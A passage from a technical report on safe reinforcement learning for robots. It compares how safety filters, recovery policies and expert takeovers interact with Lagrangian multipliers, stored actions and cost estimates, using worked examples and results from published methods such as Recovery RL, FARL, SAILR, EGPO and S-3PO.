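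Srinivasan and colleagues compared two thresholds on the lava task. With ε = 0.05 the robot took the long way around the pits, and with ε = 0.2 it went straight between them. Changing ε affected both the filter and the multiplier, so the test doesn't show which one altered the route. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) found that SQRL's critic largely identified the safe states of a simple test system, but that its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues choose ε in the first phase because testing values on the target task would be unsafe.

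Tightening the filter's threshold also changes λ, which can make the learner more or less cautious depending on what λ penalizes. In SQRL, λ penalizes proposed actions, and a lower ε makes the same proposals exceed the limit by more, so λ rises. If λ penalized recorded collisions instead, a stricter filter would prevent more of them and λ would fall.

A tiny positive budget avoids the problem Wagner and colleagues describe with a budget of zero, where λ can only rise, but it gives the multiplier a very uneven signal. In the navigation tasks of Yu and colleagues, each update of λ used 160 steps, five from each of 32 parallel simulations. At the permitted rate of one violation per 2,000 steps, about one batch in 12 contains a violation. A batch with no violations is 0.0005 below the budget, while a batch with one is 0.00575 above it, more than 11 times as far. These informative batches become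 rarer as the intervener gets better at blocking violations.

Yu and colleagues set the learning rate of λ to 0.01, more than 30 times the 0.0003 they used for the policies, although convergence proofs usually assume that λ learns more slowly than the policy. They chose the high rate so that continued violations would raise λ quickly and bring the violation rate back to its target. This worked for most of their tasks, though the violation rate still occasionally swung around the target.

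## Should the learner train on the proposed or the executed action?

When an intervener changes an action, the learner can store the action it proposed, the action the robot executed, or both. SAC and similar algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts the total future reward after a given action, and shift the policy towards actions with higher predictions. The choice of what to store matters because the critic's predictions are unreliable for proposed actions that the stored data don't cover.

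The designs compared below have no Lagrange multiplier in the task learner, but a Lagrangian learner combined with an intervener faces the same choice between proposed and executed actions, because it also learns from stored steps. SQRL does combine the two, and it partly avoids the problem because its filter only chooses among the policy's own candidate actions.

### What the critic learns from each record

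When the velocity-controlled cart from the earlier example is 0.2 m from the wall, the barrier condition limits its speed to 0.4 m/s. If the learner proposes 1.0 m/s, the filter reduces this to 0.4 m/s, and the cart moves 4 cm in 0.1 seconds.

If the memory stores the proposed action, it pairs 1.0 m/s with a movement of 4 cm. Write Φ(s, u) for the action the robot executes when the learner proposes u in state s. The critic then learns the value function of the filtered environment:

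Q_filt(s, u) = E[r + γ Q_filt(s', u')]

The discount factor is γ, the policy's next proposal is u', and executing Φ(s, u) produces the reward r and next state s'. The learning algorithm needs no changes, and the critic gets data on the same kind of actions that the policy proposes.

These records become outdated if the intervener changes. Suppose an engineer raises the barrier constant α from 2 to 3 per second. The limit rises to 0.6 m/s, so a proposal of 1.0 m/s now moves the cart 6 cm, and the old record of 4 cm is wrong. This matters little for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which discard their data after each round of updates. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC reuse old data for a long time, so their replay buffers can hold many outdated records if the recovery policy or filter keeps learning.

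If the memory stores the executed action, it pairs 0.4 m/s with 4 cm. This describes the cart's real dynamics and stays correct when the filter changes. The critic now learns the value of executing an action and letting the filter check every later one:

Q_exec(s, u_exec) = E[r + γ Q_exec(s', Φ(s', u'))]

The next action must pass through the filter before the critic evaluates it. Otherwise, the training target depends on the value of an unsafe action that never appears in the data. If the filtered next action is worth 10 but the network estimates 14 for the unfiltered one, then with γ = 0.99 the target is 3.96 too high, and further training spreads the error to earlier states. This step adds one filter calculation per record, or 256 for a batch of 256.

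The policy update can fail even with a correct target. The usual update adjusts the policy according to whether the critic's prediction rises or falls around the proposed speed of 1.0 m/s, but in this state the critic has been trained only on speeds up to 0.4 m/s. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* that the values of such proposals are ill-defined.

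On-policy algorithms have another problem with executed actions, because they assume that the current policy chose every action they learn from. Suppose the policy samples speeds from a normal distribution with mean 1.0 m/s and standard deviation 0.1 m/s, and the filter changes the speed to 0.4 m/s. The policy would almost never choose that speed, which is six standard deviations from the mean. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, therefore state that on-policy algorithms must store the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms can store either action, since they can treat the filter as an expert and learn from its actions.

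The memory can also hold two records for each correction, one with the proposed action and one with the executed action. For the cart, both correctly describe the filtered environment, because if the learner had proposed 0.4 m/s, the filter would have allowed it and the cart would have moved the same 4 cm. The second record also adds data about a safe action that the learner did not propose. Storing both records doesn't work when the intervener would reject its own action, such as a recovery policy whose safest option still exceeds the risk threshold.

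### What the comparisons found

Most researchers train the learner on the proposed action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists 13 general-purpose methods that replace or adjust unsafe actions and train on either the proposed or the executed action. Eleven use the proposed action, and six of those add a penalty when it has to be corrected. The other two use the executed action.

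Kasaura and colleagues compared the options on simulated robots with limits on joint torque or power. They used TD3, an off-policy algorithm whose policy gives one action per state instead of sampling. The filter always chose the closest allowed action. Storing proposed actions led to a higher average reward under nine of the 12 sets of limits, and the results for the other three were nearly equal. These five cases show the range, with averages over ten seeds:

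| Simulated robot and limit | Executed | Executed, with penalty | Proposed | Proposed, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm, torque | −4.7 | 9.9 | 17.8 | 19.7 |
| One-legged hopper, power | 3,151 | 3,258 | 3,354 | 3,295 |
| Running "cheetah", power | 6,062 | 6,759 | 8,255 | 8,475 |
| Two-legged walker, power | 1,479 | 4,694 | 4,460 | 4,898 |
| Two-legged walker, power and torque | 856 | 931 | 3,959 | 4,102 |

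The penalty, which grows with the size of the proposed action's violation, offset the harm from storing executed actions in one walker task but hardly helped in the other. In the executed-action version, the policy update did not account for the filter. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against changing only what the memory stores, but not against methods that also correct the update.

Krasowski and colleagues tested a simulated hovering quadrotor, averaging the results over five algorithms, some on-policy and some off-policy, with ten seeds each. Storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, both when the filter chose the closest safe action and when it substituted a random safe one. Storing the executed action, or both actions, helped when the filter chose the closest safe action but reduced performance when it chose a random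 one. This seems reasonable, since a nearby safe action gives the learner a useful example and a random one may be irrelevant to the task.

The two studies had different results for filters that choose the closest safe action. Storing executed actions did worse than storing unpenalised proposals in most of Kasaura and colleagues' tasks, but seemed to help on the quadrotor. The studies used different tasks and algorithms, so it is hard to say why. Storing proposals with a penalty did well in both studies.

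### Why Recovery RL relabels its data

Recovery RL stores the proposed action for its task policy, even when the recovery policy acted. Thananjeyan and colleagues call this relabelling. They define a filtered environment in which a proposal has its normal effect if its estimated risk is acceptable, and the effect of the recovery action otherwise:

P_filt(s' | s, u) = P(s' | s, u) if Q_risk(s, u) ≤ ε_risk, and P(s' | s, a_rec) otherwise

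Without relabelling, the task policy rarely succeeded in the basic block-lifting task. This fits the problem with executed actions described above, because the task learner is SAC, which updates its policy using the estimated values of the actions the policy proposes. The effect was large, but the test covered only one task. It also did not include executed actions with a corrected policy update, so it doesn't show that relabelling is the only solution.

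### Why FARL trains on the recovery action

FARL, the method of Li and colleagues, trains on the executed action instead. When the recovery policy steps in, FARL stores that policy's action, the resulting reward and the next state in memory. PPO then trains the task policy on this record, although the task policy did not sample the action.

PPO makes a recorded action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The advantage measures how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the update to the mean is proportional to

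advantage × (a − μ)/σ²

Suppose PPO trains the cart's policy on the filter's action of 0.4 m/s, while the policy has a mean of 1.0 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. The gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to the mean is (0.4 − 1.0)/0.1² = −60, compared with ±10 for a typical sample one standard deviation from the mean. PPO limits how far a single record can change the policy, so this large gradient doesn't necessarily cause a large policy update.

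The sign of the advantage determines which way the mean moves. If slowing down helps the task, the advantage is positive and the mean falls towards 0.4 m/s, so the learner begins to imitate the filter. If slowing down loses reward, the advantage is negative and the mean rises, so the learner proposes even faster speeds.

Li and colleagues base their case for replacing risky actions on an "action correction" theorem:

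ΔJ_FARL ≥ ΔJ_baseline + E[p_risk(s)] · δ · (1 − ε_rec) − O(ε_rec)

Here ΔJ is the improvement in performance, and p_risk(s) is the probability that the task policy proposes a risky action in state s. The recovery policy fails to give a safe action with probability at most ε_rec, and the last term is a loss proportional to that probability. The theorem assumes that the average advantage of safe actions is at least δ higher than that of risky ones.

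The proof supports having a recovery policy, but it doesn't show whether to train on that policy's actions. The baseline improvement is the average advantage of the task policy's own actions, which is zero by definition. The theorem compares this with the average advantage of the actions the robot executes after replacement, and those are the same whichever action is stored in memory.

The proof also requires recovery actions to be about as good for the task as the safe actions the policy already takes. Suppose the task policy moves slowly 80% of the time, with an advantage of 1, and takes a risky shortcut 20% of the time, with an advantage of −4. The average advantage is zero and the gap δ is 5. The recovery policy always backs away, which is safe but loses so much progress that its advantage is −6. If recovery failures are negligible, the theorem implies that replacing the shortcut with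 the recovery action gives a gain of 0.2 × 5 = 1. But the average advantage after replacement is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−6) = −0.4, so performance gets worse even though the stated assumptions hold.

### When safe actions have the higher advantage

The assumption that safe actions are better for the task suits balancing tasks, where the most stable position is both safe and well rewarded.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) built a navigation task in which an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal. The reward depends on distance to the goal, so the action that would earn the most without a filter is usually unsafe. In states like these, replacing the risky action reduces the reward, at least in the short term.

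The same issue arises for Lagrangian learners. Once training has settled, the multiplier λ stays above zero only if the robot could earn more reward by exceeding its cost budget. If safe actions always earned more, the learner would stay within budget without a penalty, and λ could fall to zero. The assumption behind FARL's theorem therefore excludes the situations where a multiplier is most useful.

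FARL nevertheless worked well in simulation. Across four manipulation tasks, it had on average 43.6% fewer episodes with failures than the same fine-tuning method without failure avoidance, and its rewards were similar or higher. Li and colleagues also tested versions with a different safety critic, or with a planner in place of the recovery policy, but none that stored proposed actions. Their results show that a learner can train successfully on recovery actions, but they don't show that this works better than relabelling.

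### What could reconcile the two results

FARL pretrains its task policy on demonstrations, so the robot can already do part of the task, and it keeps that ability even if the recovery records teach it little. It may also need fewer interventions than a robot with a new policy. A learner that starts from scratch must discover the task from its own data, and gaps in that data can stop it from succeeding at all. However, Thananjeyan and colleagues also used demonstrations to start the task policy in some environments, so this difference may be smaller than it seems.

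The choice of algorithm could matter just as much. SAC's critic rates individual actions, so it must estimate values for unsafe proposals that are missing from the executed data. FARL's version of PPO doesn't need these estimates, because its value function rates only states and it calculates advantages from the rewards that follow. Its remaining problem is that it can still learn from actions the policy would not have sampled.

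FARL learns its recovery actions from demonstrations of escaping near-failures in the same kind of task, so they may be worth imitating. But the recovery policy in Recovery RL only minimises risk, and copying it could teach a gripper to avoid the blocks it is supposed to lift.

No experiment separates these explanations. A direct test would run FARL with each kind of record, starting from both the pretrained policy and a random one. For now, the ablation in Recovery RL is the stronger evidence about what to store, because it changes only the stored action.

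### A filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues study filters that choose the closest safe action and compare two ways of including them in training. In the first, the filter is part of the environment, and the learner stores its proposed actions and learns Q_filt. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, the critic learns from executed actions, and the policy update accounts for the filter. The second approach corrects the update that performed poorly in Kasaura and colleagues' experiments.

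In theory, the two approaches have the same optimal value. In both, the policy proposes an action, the filter adjusts it, and the robot executes the result. They differ only in whether the filter counts as part of the environment or part of the policy. For any policy with a built-in filter, some policy in the filtered environment produces the same behaviour, and vice versa. The proof assumes that the set of safe actions is convex, so that there is always exactly one closest safe action.

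Even with equal optimal values, one of the learners may not find the optimum. Suppose the cart's learner proposes 0.5, 1.0 or 5.0 m/s, and the filter changes each to 0.4 m/s. Because of this action aliasing, all three proposals earn the same reward, and the learner has no evidence that 0.5 m/s is closer to the safe range than 5.0 m/s.

When the filter is treated as part of the environment, an accurate critic gives all three proposals the same value. Its predictions are constant above 0.4 m/s, so the slope there is zero and gives the policy update no direction. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

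With the filter in the policy, the critic evaluates only the executed 0.4 m/s, where its slope may be useful. The update then has to pass through the filter by the chain rule:

∂J/∂θ = (∂Q/∂u_exec) · (∂Φ/∂u) · (∂u/∂θ)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters. For the cart, Φ is the smaller of u and 0.4. Above the limit, a small change in the proposal doesn't change the executed action, so ∂Φ/∂u is zero and the whole update is zero.

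When a robot has several motors, the learner loses only part of the information. Suppose the cart can also steer with a command v, and the filter limits only its speed, turning the proposal (u, v) into (0.4, v). The matrix of derivatives, or Jacobian, has a zero for speed and a one for steering. This matrix is rank-deficient, so the learner can still improve its steering but learns nothing about its speed. If two limits apply at once, it may lose the information for both directions.

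### When aliasing does harm

Aliasing does little harm if 0.4 m/s is the best safe speed, because the cart already executes it. If the best speed is 0.2 m/s, perhaps because the goal is nearby, the learner could stay stuck at 0.4. Markgraf and colleagues give an example of each situation. In their quadrotor example, the best action was well inside the safe set, and the learner didn't find it whether the filter was in the environment or in the policy. In their navigation example, the best safe action was on the boundary. With the filter in the environment, the learner kept proposing unsafe actions, but the filter turned them into roughly the best safe one. With the filter in the policy, the learner got stuck at a corner of the safe set.

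An imperfect critic can make aliasing less harmful. Neural networks tend to produce smooth curves, so some of the critic's slope below 0.4 m/s may extend past the limit and guide the policy back. This can help when the filter is part of the environment, but not when it is part of the policy, because the algorithm then uses the filter's exact derivative, which is always zero above the limit.

Algorithms that sample their actions can also learn by comparing the rewards that follow different proposals. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, does this and also learns the value of states. If the cart's policy has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, about 31% of its proposals are below 0.4 m/s and lead to different outcomes. If the mean is 5.0, practically none are, and the learner gets no useful comparison. Markgraf and colleagues prove that A2C makes identical updates whether the filter is in the environment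 or in the policy. Their proof doesn't cover PPO or SAC, which most of the robot designs described so far use.

### Penalising the size of the correction

A common remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes an action:

r' = r − w‖u − u_safe‖²

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty, and u_safe is the filter's output. With w = 1, the cart's proposals of 0.5, 1.0 and 5.0 m/s incur penalties of 0.01, 0.36 and 21.16. All three still lead to the same movement, but their different penalties now push the learner towards proposing 0.4 m/s.

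A constant penalty for every intervention would not have this effect, because all three proposals would lose the same amount. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried several penalties for a drone and got the best results by penalizing the squared size of the correction. Penalizing corrections also gives the learner feedback earlier than penalizing violations, because a correction happens before the robot breaks a limit.

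In principle, the penalty doesn't lower the best reward the robot can earn. The policy can avoid the penalty by proposing 0.4 m/s, which produces the same movement as proposing 1.0 m/s and letting the filter correct it. In practice, a policy that explores around 0.4 m/s proposes speeds above the limit about half the time, and the penalties can push it to slower speeds even when 0.4 m/s is best.

Like Yang's penalty for using the recovery policy, w is fixed rather than adjusted to meet a constraint budget. Adding this penalty to an ordinary learner therefore doesn't combine Lagrangian learning with a recovery policy or safety filter.

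When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot restore the information lost in the filter's derivative. Markgraf and colleagues test two alternatives. One adds the squared correction to the policy's training loss. This pulls each unsafe proposal back to the boundary of the safe set, but no further, because the added term is zero once the action is safe. The other trains a second critic to predict the discounted sum of future correction penalties. This critic can also steer the policy toward actions inside the safe set that lead to fewer corrections later.

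Another option is to change how the filter maps actions. Kasaura and colleagues test radial squashing, which shrinks all proposed actions towards the centre of the safe set so that different proposals lead to different executed actions. If the cart may move at up to 0.4 m/s in either direction, proposals of 0.5 and 1.0 become about 0.34 and 0.39. But squashing also changes safe proposals, turning 0.3 into about 0.25, and proposals of 4.0 and 5.0 still give almost the same action. With SAC, radial squashing was among the best methods on some arm tasks but far behind on one with a torque limit that depended on the joint angle.

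### What the remedies changed

Markgraf and colleagues tested the remedies on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, hovering with a quadrotor, navigating around obstacles, and managing a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each method seven times and tried four penalty weights between 0.1 and 2.0. The table gives the average return with TD3, using the best of the four weights for each remedy. Values closer to zero are better.

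| Method | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| With correction penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Filter in policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| With correction in the loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| With penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, treating the filter as part of the environment worked much better than treating it as part of the policy on every task except the pendulum. Several training runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge, which fits the argument that the filter's exactly zero derivative does more harm than an imperfectly flat critic.

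With the filter in the policy, both remedies improved the average return on all four tasks. The penalty critic did better on the pendulum, quadrotor and building tasks, where safety and performance often require similar actions. Adding the correction to the loss did better in navigation, where the best safe action is often on the boundary. In the paper's statistical tests, at least one of these two versions always matched or beat putting the filter in the environment and adding a penalty.

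The ordinary correction penalty was less reliable. It helped the quadrotor and slightly improved navigation, but lowered the average return on the other two tasks at every weight. The results also varied widely between runs. Choosing the best of four weights afterwards makes all the remedies look somewhat better than choosing a weight in advance would.

Fewer interventions did not always mean a better return. On the quadrotor, a weight of 2.0 reduced average interventions per episode from 194 to 46 and improved the return. In the building task, a weight of 1.0 removed all interventions, but the return worsened from −16.1 to −23.1. In navigation, a weight of 2.0 increased interventions from 84 to 97 and lowered the return from −34.2 to −48.1.

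With A2C, the weight mattered even more. On the pendulum, the return was −177.1 without a penalty, −24.6 with a weight of 0.5 and −156.4 with a weight of 2.0. Adding the correction to the loss gave returns between −7.1 and −8.0 at all four weights. But in navigation, every remedy made A2C worse. An engineer therefore can't safely reuse a weight from one task in another, and trying several weights on a physical robot takes time.

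Putting the filter in the policy also made training with TD3 about 3.5 to 12.5 times slower. The slowdown was smallest in navigation, where the filter's calculation was simplest. For a robot with limited computing power, storing proposed actions is the easier starting point. If the filter keeps intervening, a small correction penalty is worth testing.

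## How does intervention distort cost estimates and the multiplier?

A Lagrangian learner uses the average recorded cost per episode to adjust the multiplier λ, and the individual costs to train a cost critic, a network that predicts how much cost will follow an action. The policy needs both because λ only sets how heavily the predicted cost counts. An intervener can distort both because the robot records the cost of the actions it executes, which may differ from those the learner proposed.

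Researchers have tried several fixes, only some of which involve a multiplier. Of the three that this section describes in most detail, only expert guided policy optimization combines a Lagrangian learner with an intervener. SAILR and S-3PO use an intervener without a multiplier.

### When blocked violations hide the cost

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a learner proposes 10 collisions per episode and the intervener stops 98% of them. On average, 0.2 collisions per episode still happen, against a budget of 1. With a step size of 0.05, each episode changes λ by

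0.05 × (0.2 − 1) = −0.04

If λ starts at 1, it reaches zero after 25 episodes. The learner then receives no penalty for collisions, although its policy would cause ten times the budgeted number if it ran without the intervener and every proposal led to a collision. If the update counted proposed collisions instead, λ would rise by 0.05 × (10 − 1) = 0.45 per episode and reach 12.25 after 25 episodes, assuming the learner's behaviour stayed the same.

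The more reliable the intervener, the less sensitive the multiplier is to the violations the learner proposes. With a budget of one collision per episode and an intervener that prevents 98% of proposed collisions, recorded cost exceeds the budget only if the learner proposes more than 50 per episode. In general, an intervener that misses a share m of the violations turns a budget of d into an effective budget of d/m proposals, so at a 99.9% success rate the effective budget is 1,000. If the learner has come to propose 50 collisions per episode and a sensor fault then lowers the success rate to 80%, the robot has 10 collisions per episode while λ climbs from zero.

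*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a fixed policy, the optimal λ is zero until average cost exceeds the budget, then jumps to its highest permitted value. An intervener that always keeps recorded cost below the budget can therefore keep the penalty at zero throughout training, even if cost estimates are exact.

Zero is the right value for λ if the intervener stays on the robot permanently and keeps it within budget, but not if the penalty is meant to back up an imperfect intervener or prepare the learner to run without one.

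### Why a higher multiplier may not be enough

Cost is used both to update λ and to penalize the policy, and counting proposals in the update of λ corrects only the first use. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a learner chooses once between a safe action, with no reward and no cost, and an unsafe action, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The budget is zero. The learner's cost model has no data on the unsafe event, so it predicts zero cost for both actions, and the policy takes the unsafe one. The real cost raises λ at every update, without limit, but the policy stays unsafe because λ times a predicted cost of zero is still zero.

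The counterexample has no intervener, but an intervener can leave the same gap in the data. In the collision example, only 2% of dangerous proposals lead to a recorded collision, so a critic that accurately predicts recorded cost gives each one a value of 0.02. With λ at 12.25, the penalty is about 0.25 per proposal. If the critic also counted blocked collisions, the penalty would be 12.25. The proposals therefore have to be included in both the critic's training data and the update of λ.

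Cost critics also tend to underestimate cost when nothing intervenes. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared critics' predictions with average costs over 1,000 episodes. They found consistent underestimates in both constrained methods they tested, one of which was the PID Lagrangian learner of Stooke and colleagues. They propose that this happens because a learner looking for low cost selects among noisy estimates. Suppose two actions each truly cost 5, and each estimate is independently 4 or 6 with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 4 in three cases out of four and 6 in the other, so it averages 4.5.

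Gao and colleagues correct this by storing the unsafe states the robot has visited and adding a cost in similar states. Their method has no intervener. With an effective one, the robot would visit few unsafe states, so this memory would stay nearly empty.

### When interventions add cost

With soft costs, intervention can instead inflate the cost estimate. In a second illustration, a robot has an energy budget of 50 units per episode, and the learner's own actions use 40. The recovery policy takes over ten times and adds 2 units each time, so the recorded total is 60. With a step size of 0.05, λ rises by 0.5 per episode, even though the learner's own actions are within budget.

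This is a useful signal if the learner's proposals caused the recoveries, because the learner can then avoid the extra energy by staying further from a fall. If the learner triggers five recoveries instead of ten, the total drops to 50 and λ stops rising.

The signal is noise if the learner can't influence the recoveries. For example, a poorly calibrated critic may reject safe actions, people may push the robot, or a recovery policy that is still learning may waste energy. The learner can then meet the budget only by cutting its own use from 40 to 30, perhaps by walking more slowly, while the ten recoveries continue. λ may also rise or fall because the recovery policy has changed, even if the learner hasn't.

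The critic assigns the extra 2 units of cost to whichever action the memory stores, either the proposal that triggered the recovery or the recovery action that the robot executed. If the memory stores only executed actions, the critic may teach the policy to avoid a movement that kept the robot upright, and the memory will have no record of the proposal that made that movement necessary.

Logging energy separately for the learner and the recovery policy would at least show which of them used it. A single total of 60 could come from an inefficient learner or from ten recoveries. Both errors can occur on the same robot. If collisions and energy each have a multiplier, the collision multiplier can fall to zero while the energy multiplier rises, so the learner saves energy but keeps proposing actions that would cause collisions.

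### Whose risk does the safety critic estimate?

SQRL applies its multiplier to a safety critic's estimates instead of recorded accidents, but such estimates depend on which policy acts afterwards. In Recovery RL, which has no multiplier, Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic on the combined task and recovery policy because the task policy never runs unfiltered in the environment. This method is circular, since the critic's estimates determine when the recovery policy takes over, which changes the combined policy whose risk the critic estimates.

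Suppose a proposed action brings the robot to a ledge from which an untrained recovery policy fails 40% of the time. Ignoring the discount, the action's risk is 0.4. After training, recovery fails 10% of the time, so the same action in the same state has a risk of 0.1. With a risk threshold of 0.25, the system blocks the action at first and allows it later.

That is reasonable for deciding when to intervene, because the recovery policy can now recover from the action, but it is a poor measure of how safe the learner's own choices are. If the multiplier were updated from the same estimate with a budget of 0.25, λ would rise while the recovery policy was weak and fall once it improved, even though the learner proposed the same action throughout.

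An engineer might prefer to estimate the risk of letting the task policy continue alone, because that risk doesn't depend on how well the recovery policy works. But the robot never observes the outcome, because the recovery policy takes over first. A critic trained to estimate this risk would therefore have no data on what follows blocked actions, where accuracy matters most. Getting that data requires real accidents, a simulator or a model of the robot.

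A third option is to assume that a fixed backup policy acts next. *ProSh* (2025) keeps a separate critic for the backup, which can be learned during training or computed beforehand. The critic's target then stays the same as task performance improves. The method depends heavily on the critic's accuracy, though, because its theory allows a safety error of γΔ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's error and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a critic error of 0.001 allows a safety error of 0.099. *ProSh* enforces its cost budget through the filter, so it isn't a Lagrangian pairing either.

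### SAILR compares each action with the backup

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, also use a backup policy, μ, but their method, SAILR, measures how much risk an action adds. The backup takes over when

Q_b(s, a) − Q_b(s, μ) > η

Here Q_b(s, a) is the estimated discounted probability of failure if the robot takes action a and then follows the backup. Q_b(s, μ) is the same probability if the backup takes over immediately, and η is a threshold.

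In a state where the backup would fail with probability 0.6, an action with a risk of 0.62 adds only 0.02 to that risk. This is below η = 0.05, so SAILR lets the learner keep control and explore. A rule that blocked every action with a risk above 0.25 would call the backup here, even though the backup is barely safer.

A takeover ends the episode for the learner. The learner's data contain the proposed action, a penalty of 1 and a final state with no further reward. They exclude the backup's steps, so the costs of those steps don't count as the learner's.

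SAILR uses a fixed penalty and no multiplier. Wagener and colleagues prove that if the rule permits at least one action in every state, the optimal policy for the learner's modified problem never triggers a takeover, whatever the size of the penalty. This suggests that a multiplier is not needed for takeovers, although a real learner only approximates the optimal policy.

They also bound the learned policy's probability of failure when it runs alone. It exceeds the backup's estimated risk by at most

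(σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

where σ measures how far the risk estimate falls short of being conservative, and ε how far the learner is from the optimum. With γ = 0.99 and σ + η = 0.001, the first term is 0.1. At 0.01 it is already 1, and the bound says nothing. The guarantee is therefore useful only with a very accurate risk estimate and a strict threshold.

In simulation, SAILR trained a point robot to circle quickly inside a narrow area and a half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, to keep one body part within a range of heights. The baselines were a trust-region method, a Lagrangian learner, and that same learner combined with a conservative critic that filters actions. SAILR had far fewer violations during training than all three, by orders of magnitude on the half-cheetah. It also started with a backup policy and, in some versions, a model of the robot, so its treatment of takeovers can't explain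 the whole difference.

One version of SAILR reproduced the hidden-cost problem on the half-cheetah. A simple rule predicted the robot's height after the next action and called the backup if it was too close to a limit. Training produced no violations, but the final policy was consistently unsafe without the rule. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the rule rejected every action in some states. The learner may then do best by collecting reward before taking the penalty. For example, fifty steps with a reward of 1 each, followed by a penalty of 1, still total 49 before discounting. Increasing the penalty doesn't reliably solve this, because the optimal policy can still enter such states under any finite penalty. An adjustable multiplier might therefore fail here too.

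### A budget for takeovers

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) adjust the penalty for takeovers in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*. Their method, EGPO, combines a Lagrangian multiplier with expert intervention. It trains a SAC learner to drive a simulated car, and an expert driving policy takes over whenever it assigns too low a probability to the learner's action. The multiplier's cost is the number of takeovers, with a budget of 20 per episode.

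A separate critic predicts how many takeovers will follow an action, so takeovers affect both λ and the direction of the policy update. In the collision example, counting takeovers would give 9.8 dangerous proposals per episode, while counting collisions gives 0.2.

Peng and colleagues trained on 100 road scenes and tested on 50 others without the expert. They repeated each experiment with five seeds:

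| Training method | Success rate in tests | Cost per test episode |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| EGPO without the takeover penalty | 0% | 1.00 |
| EGPO without the PID update of λ | 67% | 0.59 |
| EGPO without the driving reward | 79% | 0.43 |
| Lagrangian SAC without an expert | 65% | 2.21 |

Without the takeover penalty, the learner drove straight towards the edge of the road. This made the expert take over, and the expert's good driving then earned the reward. In tests without the expert, the car left the road every time.

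This experiment compares training with and without the multiplier while keeping the intervener the same, which the Recovery RL experiments did not do. The multiplier made a very large difference. However, Peng and colleagues didn't try a fixed penalty, so the result is stronger evidence for penalising takeovers than for adjusting the penalty during training. The multiplier also applied to takeovers rather than to a soft cost such as energy.

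A learner can learn a lot from takeovers. With the driving reward set to zero, the learner still succeeded in 79% of tests. But the usefulness of takeovers depends on the expert. When Peng and colleagues substituted experts that succeeded in only 60% or 30% of tests, training became less safe and the learner earned less reward. They suggest that weak experts took over too erratically for the learner to explore well.

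A takeover budget also fails if the learner can't avoid takeovers. At the strictest setting of the switch, the expert controls every step, so nothing the learner does can lower the cost. This is an extreme case of the noise in the energy example. Peng and colleagues report that λ becomes very large at this setting and damages training.

The main experiments assume a good expert already exists. Peng and colleagues trained theirs with a Lagrangian version of PPO, very large batches and extra penalties for danger, so some of the accidents happened during the expert's training rather than the learner's. In a preliminary test on one simulated map, a person supervised the learner instead, and it reached a 90% success rate after 15,000 steps with a total training cost of about 6. Two Lagrangian learners without supervision trained for 185,000 and 200,000 steps and accumulated costs of several hundred.

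### S-3PO simulates the blocked action

A takeover count treats a proposal that would have grazed an obstacle the same as one that would have hit it at full speed. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, measure the difference with a model. Their method, S-3PO, trains behind a safety filter and uses a safety index φ, which is zero or negative in safe states. For each proposed action a, the filter finds the closest safe action a*. The model f predicts the next state for both, and the difference in safety is the imaginary cost:

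Δφ = φ(f(s, a)) − φ(f(s, a*))

Suppose the velocity-controlled cart is 5 cm from the wall, φ is its position minus the wall's, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. A proposal of 1.0 m/s would put the cart 5 cm past the wall, so the filter reduces it to 0.5 m/s so that the cart just reaches the wall. The recorded collision cost is zero and the imaginary cost is 0.05. A proposal of 2.0 m/s leads to the same executed action but has an imaginary cost of 0.15.

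S-3PO then limits the worst imaginary cost in an episode. It keeps a running maximum and counts only increases above it. If the imaginary costs are 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, the increases are 0, 0.02, 0.03 and 0, which add up to the maximum of 0.05. This turns a limit on every step into a limit on one sum, which a standard constrained method can handle.

S-3PO's learner uses a trust region instead of a multiplier. At each update, it searches for a policy close to the current one that earns more reward and keeps an upper bound on the worst imaginary cost at or below zero. If no such policy exists, the update only reduces imaginary cost. The learner prioritizes this reduction early in training and improves reward later. S-3PO is therefore not a true example of the combination this report covers, though a Lagrangian learner could use the same cost.

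### What the equivalence lemma covers

Sun and colleagues prove that, for a given policy and safe starting state, two conditions are equivalent:

1. In training with the filter, the episode has no imaginary cost.
2. Without the filter, the episode has no safety violation.

If there is no imaginary cost, the filter never changes an action. Because the dynamics are deterministic, the robot would take the same actions and follow the same path without the filter. Conversely, if the unfiltered path is always safe, the filter would never intervene on it.

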